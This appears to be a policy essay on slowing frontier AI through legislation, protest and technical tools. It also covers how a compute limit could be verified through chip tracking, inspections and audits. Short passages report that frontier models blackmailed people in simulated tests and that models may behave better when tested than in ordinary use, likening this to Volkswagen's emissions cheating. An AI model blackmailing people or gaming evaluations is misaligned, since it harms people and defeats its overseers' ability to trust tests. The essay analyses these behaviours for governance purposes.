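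Common knowledge can form quickly. In the summer of 2025 Senator Ted Cruz championed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and for weeks it looked as if it might pass as part of a budget bill. A compromise then collapsed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Cruz voted with the majority. By late 2026 a similar shift may have been starting on federal rules. Sanders told CNN that people in the Senate were "beginning to wake up", according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). But most of these lawmakers want safety rules, and knowing that their colleagues do too doesn't lead to a moratorium.

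Public opposition has not become federal AI law. The Associated Press considered the Sanders–Casar bill unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. A month after voters rejected data centers in almost every place that voted on them, Trump signed a permitting law that activists had fought under the slogan "No Dirty Data Center Deal". The House had passed it by 249 to 176, according to Incumbent's *Where bills stand in the 119th Congress* (2026). Many of those members will be gone in January, so the vote is weak evidence about the next Congress.

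A veto would be harder for the next Congress to overcome than a filibuster. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. If every Democrat voted together, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, but 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override a veto. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong bill after such a defeat. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the threat of a veto to push Congress toward light rules instead.

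### Could a moratorium come suddenly?

Some people who want to stop advanced AI think politics could go straight to a stop, without weaker rules first. They see little middle ground between a public too calm to demand anything substantial and one so upset that getting rid of advanced AI chips seems moderate. People who take extinction seriously will often also fear for their jobs or dislike the idea of humans becoming obsolete, so they have little reason to prefer a safer route to the same future. A stop is also easier to understand than a licensing scheme, which requires people to trust experts and depends on getting the details right.

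The idea that only a narrow range separates a calm public from a radical one doesn't fit late 2026 well. The public is alarmed enough for politicians to notice, yet more Americans want AI slowed than stopped, and most of the proposals in Congress involve audits and testing. If the range were that narrow, the country should have passed through it faster.

A catastrophe could still turn public opposition into AI law. In October 2010, the German parliament extended the lives of the country's nuclear reactors. After the Fukushima disaster the following March, it voted in June 2011 to close all of them by 2022. But the German antinuclear movement had spent decades laying the groundwork for that vote. The last reactors ran until 2023, and a frontier AI developer could train several generations of models in the years between the vote and their closure.

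A more modest view is that public opposition mostly slows AI development. It is better at preventing things than at starting them, and it can create obstacles in many places at once. Attorneys general investigate unpopular companies, cities ban particular uses, and employees are more willing to blow the whistle if they expect sympathy. Companies may spend more on safety, or at least on appearing safe, because they can't tell which official will act against them next. The combined pressure can be effective even if each individual measure fails.

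So far, public opposition has been better at blocking things than at producing new laws. Opponents have blocked data centers and helped defeat the ban on state AI laws. But blocking works best where a company needs permission. Companies need permits to build data centers, but no American law requires them to get permission to train a frontier model, so slowing training would take a new law.

### What happened to the bills?

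California came close to enacting a law that could have delayed the release of an AI model. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage.

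Polls found majority support for the bill, and the Hollywood actors' union and more than 100 employees of AI companies backed it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it. Partly at Anthropic's suggestion, lawmakers dropped a proposed new regulator and most of the state's power to sue over harm that had not yet occurred. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people a false sense of security. Few voters cared enough about AI in 2024 for the veto to hurt him politically.

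A year later Newsom signed a weaker bill, SB 53. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Lawmakers removed a provision that would have required outside audits from 2030. Public support probably helped keep the issue on the agenda after the veto, but an expert report that Newsom commissioned had more influence on the law's contents.

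New York's RAISE Act lost more. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to replace much of it with rules close to California's. Those changes removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fine for a repeat violation from $30 million to $3 million. Public pressure helped the bill pass the legislature by large margins, but the governor negotiated the final terms when few voters were watching.

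The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. It would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The June draft it was based on would have overridden state laws for three years, and one safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger bill in early 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models, because Democrats' large majorities give them less need to compromise.

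In June, Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, 2026). In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. It would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

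To block a model, the government would also have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the court would have to weigh the harm of blocking the model to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it available. Anthropic's draft bill would let evaluators certify themselves, while the FRONTIER Act would license them. The draft would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois and prevent state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Hashim prefers the draft to the FRONTIER Act in some areas, including company security and the risks of AI that automates AI research.

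Safety advocates objected within days. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that one called himself "viscerally angry" and that Anthropic promised to revise the wording on state laws. The pressure came from specialists who had read the draft, not from the general public. Without them, few voters would have known that the bill might make a dangerous model harder to stop.

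| | Status in early December 2026 | Strongest power over developers | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Might have delayed some releases |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Fines up to $1 million | Negligible |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | Fines up to $3 million | Negligible |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | Required outside audits | Probably small |
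| Anthropic's draft | Under revision | Court order against an imminent catastrophe | None outside an emergency |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Unveiled, long odds | Pause, with prison for violators | Large, if enforced |

Governors have signed only bills that can't delay a model. Even audits might not slow development much. If an evaluator took four weeks to examine each finished model, customers would get it four weeks later, but the company could use that time to train the next one. A law can directly affect the pace of development only if it covers training or the use of new models inside the company.

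### What did the industry's election money buy?

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle. Super PACs are political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) describes two competing networks. AI industry insiders paid for much of the campaign on both sides. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has significant backing from Anthropic.

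*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, more than 40 percent of it for or against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

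After that, the AI super PACs mostly avoided close contests. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest exception was South Carolina, where Leading the Future's Republican arm and a group that supports data centers spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1 to 46.7 percent.

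These results don't separate any backlash against candidates who took AI money from the national swing, because Democrats won unexpectedly in many places that November. Republicans backed by Public First struggled too. Its Republican arm spent $857,426 on Scott Singer in Florida, and he lost to a Democrat whom Leading the Future supported.

The money may have mattered more as a threat. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) argues that the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs got much of their influence in Congress from lawmakers' fear of them, and that their losses have weakened that fear. The same is probably true of AI super PACs. A legislator who expects an $8 million attack may drop a bill before anyone spends a dollar, so the groups' election results understate the influence of their money. Leading the Future began with about $100 million and finished with just over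 $20 million, but its donors can easily afford to refill it before 2028.

### How can mobilization misfire?

Public pressure can make AI a party issue. Republicans have become less likely than Democrats to say AI is moving too fast, and Trump opposes a slowdown. If slowing AI becomes a Democratic cause, a bill to do so becomes easier to pass in a Democratic Congress but less likely to win the 11 Republican senators it might need to override a veto. The Senate passed major amendments to the Clean Air Act in 1990 with 89 votes, but in 2022 it passed the country's largest climate law with no Republican votes. Public First supports candidates from both parties, presumably to keep AI from becoming a party issue.

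Public pressure can also produce rules aimed at the wrong problem. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that a popular movement might drop extinction risk in favor of more popular causes, such as child safety and data-center moratoriums. The federal bills partly support this worry. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both override state laws on frontier AI but explicitly leave state child-safety laws alone. Lawmakers can therefore meet voters' demands and still weaken the rules that matter most for frontier models.

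Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will act on AI one way or another, and that whoever organizes will shape the result. McCoy thinks extinction risk will never draw hundreds of people to a protest, but jobs, surveillance and children will. A March 2026 protest in San Francisco that asked AI companies to stop racing drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, which supports McCoy's view.

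Violence is the most serious way mobilization can go wrong. Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He had written online about extinction risk from AI, and officers reportedly found a manifesto with the home addresses of other AI executives. Over about two years he had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Many people on social media cheered the attacker.

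Organizers reply that a movement gives angry people an alternative to violence. They point to climate activists, who have told the public for decades that the stakes are existential without producing a wave of attacks on oil executives. The argument is reasonable but hard to test, since nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without the movement. Campaigners can also speak carelessly. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman later said he regretted the wording.

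### Do protests and radical groups help?

Peaceful protest can change votes. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) compared places where rain kept people home from the anti-tax Tea Party rallies of April 15, 2009, with places that had been equally likely to get rain but stayed dry. Each additional protester led to roughly 7 to 14 more Republican votes in 2010, and members of Congress from places with bigger rallies voted more conservatively. If the same ratio applied to AI, 200 protesters would add at most about 2,800 votes, enough to decide only the closest House races.

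Violent protest can have the opposite effect. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent in counties near nonviolent Black-led protests in the 1960s. Using rainfall again, it estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percent. Muñoz and Anduiza's *'If a fight starts, watch the crowd'* (2019) used a survey that was under way in Barcelona when riots broke out. People interviewed after the riots began were 12 percentage points less likely to support 15-M, Spain's anti-austerity protest movement.

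Radical groups can still make moderate ones look better. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments about animal rights and climate change, with 2,772 participants. Those who read about a faction with radical tactics supported the moderate faction more, because it seemed less extreme by comparison. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil activists blocked a motorway around London. Support for a more moderate group, Friends of the Earth, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. The survey had no comparison group, so something else that week could explain such a small rise.

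The experiments depended on people being able to tell the factions apart. That is harder when a suspected attacker has spent time in a moderate group's chat server, so PauseAI had a practical as well as a moral reason to condemn the attack quickly. The attack doesn't seem to have reduced the demand for slower AI, which was at least as high in early May, a few weeks after the attack, as in February, though the figures come from different pollsters. A deadly attack, or one by a known member of a campaign group, could do much more damage.

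## Can technical tools change the incentives?

Technical tools can make racing less profitable or harder to hide, but usually only if someone is willing to penalize the companies caught doing it.

The case for preferring technical work to protest has four premises. The first is that incentives push companies and states to keep developing AI. The second is that protest doesn't change those incentives, so a company that gives in to protesters falls behind one that doesn't. The third is that tools can change them, either by altering what developers gain from racing or by making racing visible. The fourth is that a few skilled people can build the tools, while a mass movement needs millions. If all four are right, technical work is the more realistic way to slow AI.

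Protest can sometimes change incentives. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a proposed data center. The developer presumably still wanted a data center, but building one had become harder. Public pressure could go further by winning a law that penalizes every company that races to build advanced AI. No such law has passed yet, but technical tools haven't changed every company's incentives either.

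### Steinhardt's argument

In *Building technology to drive AI governance*, Jacob Steinhardt makes the fullest case for technical work. He runs Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, so he is recommending his own line of work. He wants better rules and wants AI companies to behave better. These changes may or may not slow the companies down.

Steinhardt suggests that people with technical skills build technology that changes what people know about AI, what companies gain from good behavior, and which options are available. He argues that doing safety research inside an AI company does little to change the pressures on it, and that its leaders can set the research aside when those pressures grow. He also argues that technical people who go into politics give up their main advantage to compete with experienced operators in a crowded field.

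He thinks technology has repeatedly led to better rules by improving measurement and lowering costs. Records of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere showed governments where the climate was heading, and genetic sequencing of bacteria lets health officials trace an outbreak to the food that caused it. Cheap solar power made clean energy the profitable choice, and cheaper batteries made it easier to cut emissions without driving less.

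A missing tool can also lead to bad policy. *An Overview of Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, 2025) gives the example of watermarking, which hides a mark in AI-generated content so that others can identify it. Policymakers promoted watermarking while its effectiveness was still uncertain.

### Methane from space

Steinhardt's leading example is methane, a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from oil and gas sites. Infrared instruments on satellites can now trace large leaks to a particular operator. Steinhardt writes that operators repair major leaks within days of detection, and that the technology led the EU to set satellite-verified standards for imported fuel.

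Most satellite alerts get no response, however. The United Nations sends governments free warnings about large methane leaks, and only around 12 percent received a response in 2025, according to *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System* by the IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency. Down To Earth's *Plug the leaks* puts the 2024 figure at 1 percent. Some governments lack the technical means to respond, so a missing response doesn't always mean they are indifferent. But the IEA also advises countries to give officials clear legal authority to make operators act.

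The alerts have still contributed to more than 40 fixes since 2024, and the UN compares the benefit to removing a year's emissions from almost 24 million gasoline cars. Martin Krause of the UN Environment Programme says in UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026) that "the challenge is no longer finding emissions but acting on them".

The EU has meanwhile postponed its methane rules for imported fuel, even though the satellites were working. Importers warned that they might not find enough compliant fuel while war in the Middle East was straining energy markets. *Big Oil’s campaign to stop EU methane restrictions is working* (Munster, 2026) describes how the fossil fuel industry and the US government pushed for a delay, and at least 12 member states had joined them by June. The European Commission "bowed to pressure" and proposed a one-year postponement, according to CEPS's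 *The Methane Regulation has been postponed*. Negotiators extended this to two years, and the European Parliament approved the delay on November 26 by 341 votes to 224, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back 2-year delay of methane monitoring for EU's energy importers* (2026).

### Fuel economy without fines

Steinhardt's second example of measurement is the chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers on which a car drives in place against simulated road resistance. It lets regulators measure fuel use the same way every time, which made the US fuel-economy standards (CAFE) possible.

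By 2024, a carmaker whose fleet missed the fuel economy standard owed $17 per vehicle for each tenth of a mile per gallon it fell short. If a fleet of 100,000 cars fell short by an average of one mile per gallon, the fine would be $170 per car, or $17 million. Some carmakers paid the fines and kept building less efficient vehicles because their profits on those vehicles easily covered the cost, according to Harvard EELP's *Corporate Average Fuel Economy Penalties*.

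In July 2025 Congress set the fine for missing passenger-car fuel economy standards to zero. The law firm Sidley's *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties for Passenger Cars* explains that the standards remain law and that carmakers must still calculate and report their fuel economy. Regulators can still measure violations but can't fine anyone for them. Sidley adds that a future Congress could restore the fines without passing the whole law again. A measuring tool can therefore remain in place after lawmakers lose interest in enforcing the rules, and it makes enforcement easier to resume if they change their minds.

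### Cheap milk safety and cheap solar power

Pasteurization, which kills germs in milk by heating it, supports the claim about falling costs. It cost less than half a cent per gallon in 1922 and made milk last longer, so distributors had their own reasons to use it. *Milk Pasteurization and Mortality* (Feigenbaum, Hoehn-Velasco and Wahlers, 2026) compares American cities before and after they made pasteurization compulsory, and finds that these laws cut typhoid illness and deaths by 32 to 34 percent.

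Pasteurization did more to make milk safe than measurement alone because it removed the danger instead of just reporting it. Cities had already set limits on the bacteria in milk and tested cows for tuberculosis, but Feigenbaum and colleagues cite research that found these rules didn't measurably reduce deaths. Inspections were expensive and infrequent, and cities often didn't enforce the limits.

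Pasteurization was cheap, but getting it adopted still took years of politics. *Making American milk safe*, published by Works in Progress, describes strong medical opposition to it in the United States even after scientists had shown that milk could carry dangerous diseases. Chicago took eight years to get from its first pasteurization law to a full mandate, according to *Pure Milk Is Better Than Purified Milk* (2007). In New York, the philanthropist Nathan Straus opened a depot for pasteurized milk in 1893, and Steinhardt himself credits subsidized depots with proving that there was a market.

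Politics also made solar power cheap. Steinhardt attributes the fall in its price to growing production, since manufacturers find cheaper methods as they make more panels. Governments created much of the demand for those panels. The cost of solar modules fell by 97 percent from 1980 to 2012. MIT researchers found that policies that expanded the market, such as subsidies, accounted for about 60 percent of the decline and publicly funded research for roughly 30 percent, according to MIT News' *Explaining the plummeting cost of solar power*.

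Solar power also differs from Steinhardt's proposals for AI in a way that matters for a slowdown. A solar farm can replace a coal plant, whereas a cheap safety test is a step towards selling a frontier model. The closest equivalent to solar power would be a safer kind of AI that did the same work for less money, which Steinhardt doesn't propose.

### How far have the AI tools come?

The technical tools that need the least cooperation from AI developers have advanced the furthest. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own, measured by how long the tasks take people. When Steinhardt wrote, that length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and warned that the relevant abilities were getting harder to measure.

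Steinhardt also wanted public scores for faults such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). He hoped that companies would compete on these scores as they do on rankings of ability. Petrova and Burden (2026) have since tested 24 frontier models on 904 scenarios covering honesty, manipulation, scheming and other behavior. Even the best models had gaps in some categories. Their employer, Prolific, publishes the rankings. Nobody has yet shown that developers lose customers because of a low rank.

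Published tests can lead a developer to fix a fault, though. After researchers found that frontier models would blackmail people in simulated scenarios, Anthropic said on its alignment blog that it had made substantial progress on those tests. But a model that no longer blackmails people in a well-known scenario might still do it in an unfamiliar one.

Evaluation also needs less human labor than it once did. Steinhardt notes that METR often spent months of staff time on a single set of tests. Petrova and Burden used AI models as judges, after checking the models' verdicts against people's. Running 904 scenarios on 24 models produces at least 21,696 transcripts, and at ten minutes each, one person would need nearly two years of full-time work to read them. An AI judge might favor models from its own developer, so Prolific checked for this on about 450 transcripts. According to 3Blue1Brown's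 *3b1b Talent*, Transluce has trained AI agents to search for prompts that bring out rare bad behavior, which ordinary tests can miss.

Tests that a regulator could enforce are less advanced. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate frontier models with standardized methods, but Steinhardt points out that developers largely decide how to measure their own systems. *The Moral Check* (2026), a review of AI governance, finds strong evidence that companies complete their paperwork but weak evidence that it prevents harm. Compute accounting, which would show regulators how much compute a training run used, was still at an early stage when Steinhardt wrote. It also depends on ways to check chips and data centers.

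Steinhardt's last proposal is for audits that protect trade secrets. An auditor could run tests inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer, without being able to copy the model. Or a company could use cryptography to prove a fact about its training without revealing anything else. For now, auditors mostly rely on companies' permission, as METR's researchers did when Anthropic let them see its internal data in autumn 2026.

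### Detection and punishment

Suppose the two companies from the earlier example agree to pause. Each gets 3 if both comply, and a company that secretly races while the other pauses gets 4. With monitoring, inspectors detect cheating with probability *p*, and the authorities punish detected cheating with probability *q*. A punished company gets 1.

The chance of punishment is *pq*, so a company that cheats gets an average payoff of 4(1 − *pq*) + 1 × *pq*, or 4 − 3*pq*. A company that complies gets 3. Complying is at least as good as cheating only if *pq* is one-third or more.

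If inspectors catch 90 percent of cheats, *q* must be at least about 0.37 to deter cheating. If *q* is only 0.2, even a detector that caught every cheat would leave cheating worth 3.4, so the company would still race.

Better detection therefore matters only within a certain range of political will. Suppose a new tool raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.9. It changes companies' decisions only if *q* is between 0.37 and 0.67. Above that range, they would have complied without the tool, and below it, they will cheat anyway.

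A harsher penalty can make up for weak enforcement. The table gives the lowest *q* at which complying pays as well as cheating.

| Payoff to a punished cheat | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.56 | Impossible |
| −2 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| −6 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

But officials may be less willing to impose a penalty that could ruin a company, especially if many voters' savings depend on it. Current AI penalties, by contrast, are too small. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would do little to deter a company that stood to gain billions by racing.

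Less burdensome audits also help. If inspections and leaked secrets reduce a complying company's payoff by 0.5, to 2.5, *pq* must be at least one-half. If better tools cut that loss to 0.1, *pq* only has to be about 0.37. This is the best argument for Steinhardt's privacy-preserving audits, since they could make an agreement hold without a stronger will to punish.

Trust still matters, because these thresholds apply only if the rival complies. Suppose a company punished for cheating gets a payoff of 1 even if both companies cheat. If *pq* is one-half and we ignore the cost of audits, a company should comply only if it thinks its rival is at least 50 percent likely to comply.

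Steinhardt doesn't deny that tools need political support, but he thinks voters and policymakers already want to regulate AI and lack good measurements, cheap evaluations and well-specified policies. He also expects disruption from AI to create an opportunity for new rules, and wants the tools ready by then. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly warns that pacing AI will be impossible without preparation now.

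The polls support Steinhardt's claim that the public wants rules, but governors have so far signed only laws with weak penalties. His argument therefore depends more on public opposition than it first appears to. Tools can raise *p* and lower the cost of complying, but *q* depends mostly on politics. Detection can sometimes raise *q* too, because campaigners and prosecutors can act on a documented violation.

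### Would AI companies let the tools in?

If pressure keeps companies racing, it may also keep them from adopting tools that would stop them. *The Moral Check* concludes that commercial competition leads companies to bypass voluntary tripwires, the warning signs at which they have promised to stop. Companies can also weaken the laws that would make such tools compulsory. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* accuses Anthropic of having watered down bills.

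Outsiders can use some technical tools without a company's permission. Satellites can observe an oil company's sites, and anyone can test an AI model that is on sale. But a slowdown requires outsiders to examine training runs and unreleased models, which they can't do without the developer's permission.

A company that would pause if its rivals also paused has a reason to want such tools, as long as they cover everyone.

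### Gamed tests and false assurance

Volkswagen showed how a company can defeat a test. It sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during them. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

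Independent researchers at West Virginia University first raised questions about emissions from Volkswagen's cars, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. The case supports the premise that a few skilled people can have a large effect, but the researchers needed a law that regulators were ready to enforce. The cheating also went on for years before it was exposed.

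AI tests may be easier to game than emissions tests. Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that cheated, whereas an AI model could learn to behave better under testing without its developer intending it. Evaluators can keep their tests secret, change them often and watch how models behave in ordinary use, but much of this requires developers to give them access.

A test can also shield a company from criticism even if the company hasn't become any safer. One commenter on Steinhardt's essay warned of tools that create "the appearance of accountability without the substance". The commenter noted that when someone asks an AI model why it gave an answer, the explanation is more generated text and may not match what happened inside the model.

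Competition among evaluators could make this worse. Frazier, Hadfield and Freedman (2026) discuss in *Scaling Laws* the worry that regulatory markets, in which private organizations do part of a regulator's job, could lead to a race to the bottom. If developers choose and pay their own evaluators, the most lenient one may get the most business. A government can reduce this risk by assigning evaluators itself and withdrawing the licenses of those that miss serious faults.

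### Who controls the monitoring?

Monitoring gives power to whoever runs it. A government that knows who is training which models could block a dangerous project, but it could also protect a favored company or watch researchers it dislikes. Compliance costs are harder for small developers to bear. A limit that covers only some of the leading companies also helps the others pull ahead.

Good design can reduce these dangers. With a high compute threshold, inspectors would deal with only a handful of companies, and they could report whether a training run exceeded the limit without disclosing anything else about it. A limit that held back all the leading companies equally would give smaller ones time to catch up. But a later government could lower the threshold or demand more information, and most of the system it needed would already exist. Courts and legislatures would have to prevent this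 because technical tools can't.

### Could safer AI arrive faster?

Fast, reliable tests may also speed up the release of AI. If an evaluation takes one week instead of eight, customers can get each new model seven weeks earlier, and the company sooner earns revenue that it can spend on training the next one. Tests may also reassure cautious customers, such as hospitals and banks, who would otherwise wait.

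Some supporters of technical work would welcome this. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to build up their ability to respond to AI while avoiding overregulation in the short term, and argue that making AI safer need not slow it down. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends that any intervention minimize delays to the spread of existing AI, and ideally accelerate it. Technical work thus gains allies that a campaign for a pause would never win, but they may oppose using the tools to slow AI.

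Whether faster release is a problem depends on what the tests can catch. People could safely keep drinking as much milk after pasteurization because heating reliably killed the germs. If AI tests were as reliable, there would be less reason to delay. If they catch common faults but miss rare catastrophic ones, they could give companies and customers the confidence to build and adopt dangerous systems faster. A law could prevent some of this by requiring companies to pass the tests before further training or internal use, as well as before release.

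## Could a limit on AI training be checked today?

Inspectors could probably check today whether large, known data centers are complying with a limit on AI training, if the countries involved let them in. They would rely mostly on people, cameras and the ability to switch chips off, because most of the technology that could replace these is still only a prototype or an idea. Small hidden clusters of chips are much harder to find, and they become more dangerous as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute.

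### A full scheme, step by step

Verification means checking that a company or state keeps to a limit without relying on its word. One of the most detailed plans for it is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) imagine a coalition led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, builds on it in *The Closing Window*.

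The treaty would start by banning any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than that. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Governments can't recall the many models that are already public, but they could limit how much anyone improves them.

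Next, governments would gather the chips. The treaty measures clusters in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Within 120 days, every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared, monitored site. Large data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership. Each country would give the coalition a register of its chips, update it at least every 90 days, and announce any transfer two weeks ahead.

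The limit of 16 is a compromise. A cluster that size cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own one. At a realistic speed, it would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A lower limit would be safer, but inspectors would have to find smaller clusters.

The coalition would also track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and halt production at any factory it couldn't track. Tracking new chips is easier than finding old ones because few companies are involved. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them.

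Inspectors would check what the chips at the declared sites are doing, using cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of work the owner says it did. If they couldn't rule out prohibited training, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

Finally, the treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much cheaper to train. The United States and China would check each other's compliance using their own intelligence services and inspections of suspicious sites. Even if inspections would work, the two countries might not accept them.

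### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own. A complete check has to establish that chip owners did the computing they declared, that this computing followed the rules, and that they did no other large-scale computing on declared or hidden chips.

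The first layer uses the chips themselves. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and that software could keep a signed record of the chip's work. Confidential computing provides secure enclaves for testing models, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic. But a country that wanted to cheat would have physical control of its chips, and hackers have often beaten these protections. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of these technologies. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues' figures imply that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

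Two more layers put separate devices around the chips. Network taps would copy a sample of the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declared work. The best versions would require manufacturers to redesign the networking hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler option, tapping the connection between a data center's clusters and the outside world, but this would reveal nothing about undeclared clusters.

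Inspectors would rerun random parts of a developer's declared training on computers they trust. They would also use analog sensors to measure things like power use and check whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. A developer might still be able to fake records of training it never did. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates cryptographic proof of training as still needing research and development. It found no prototype of a system in which a training run could start only after several parties had signed for it.

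The last three layers are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They need little new technology, and developing a frontier model involves many people who could report a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. But a government could choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely, and automating research with AI would leave fewer potential witnesses.

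The table also includes some supporting methods. The last column is a judgment based on these papers and on the tests described below.

| Method | What it could detect | How it could fail | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Missing chips, tampering, chips that should be off | Staged sites, and little view of what a running chip computes | Routine at nuclear sites, could start now |
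| Security features in chips | Prohibited work on declared chips | Hacking, design flaws | Limited pilots |
| Network taps | Work that doesn't match the declaration | Encrypted or unseen traffic | Mostly an idea |
| Power and current sensors | Hidden training on declared chips | Disguised work, corrupted recordings | Laboratory prototype |
| Rerunning declared work | False records | Forged records that pass the test | Research stage |
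| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything that staff know about | Loyal or frightened staff | Could start now |
| Intelligence services | Secret projects and sites | Counterintelligence | In use |
| Satellite images | Large hidden data centers | Small or disguised sites | In use |
| Location checks on chips | Chips in the wrong country | Older chips, chips in storage | Possible within about a year |

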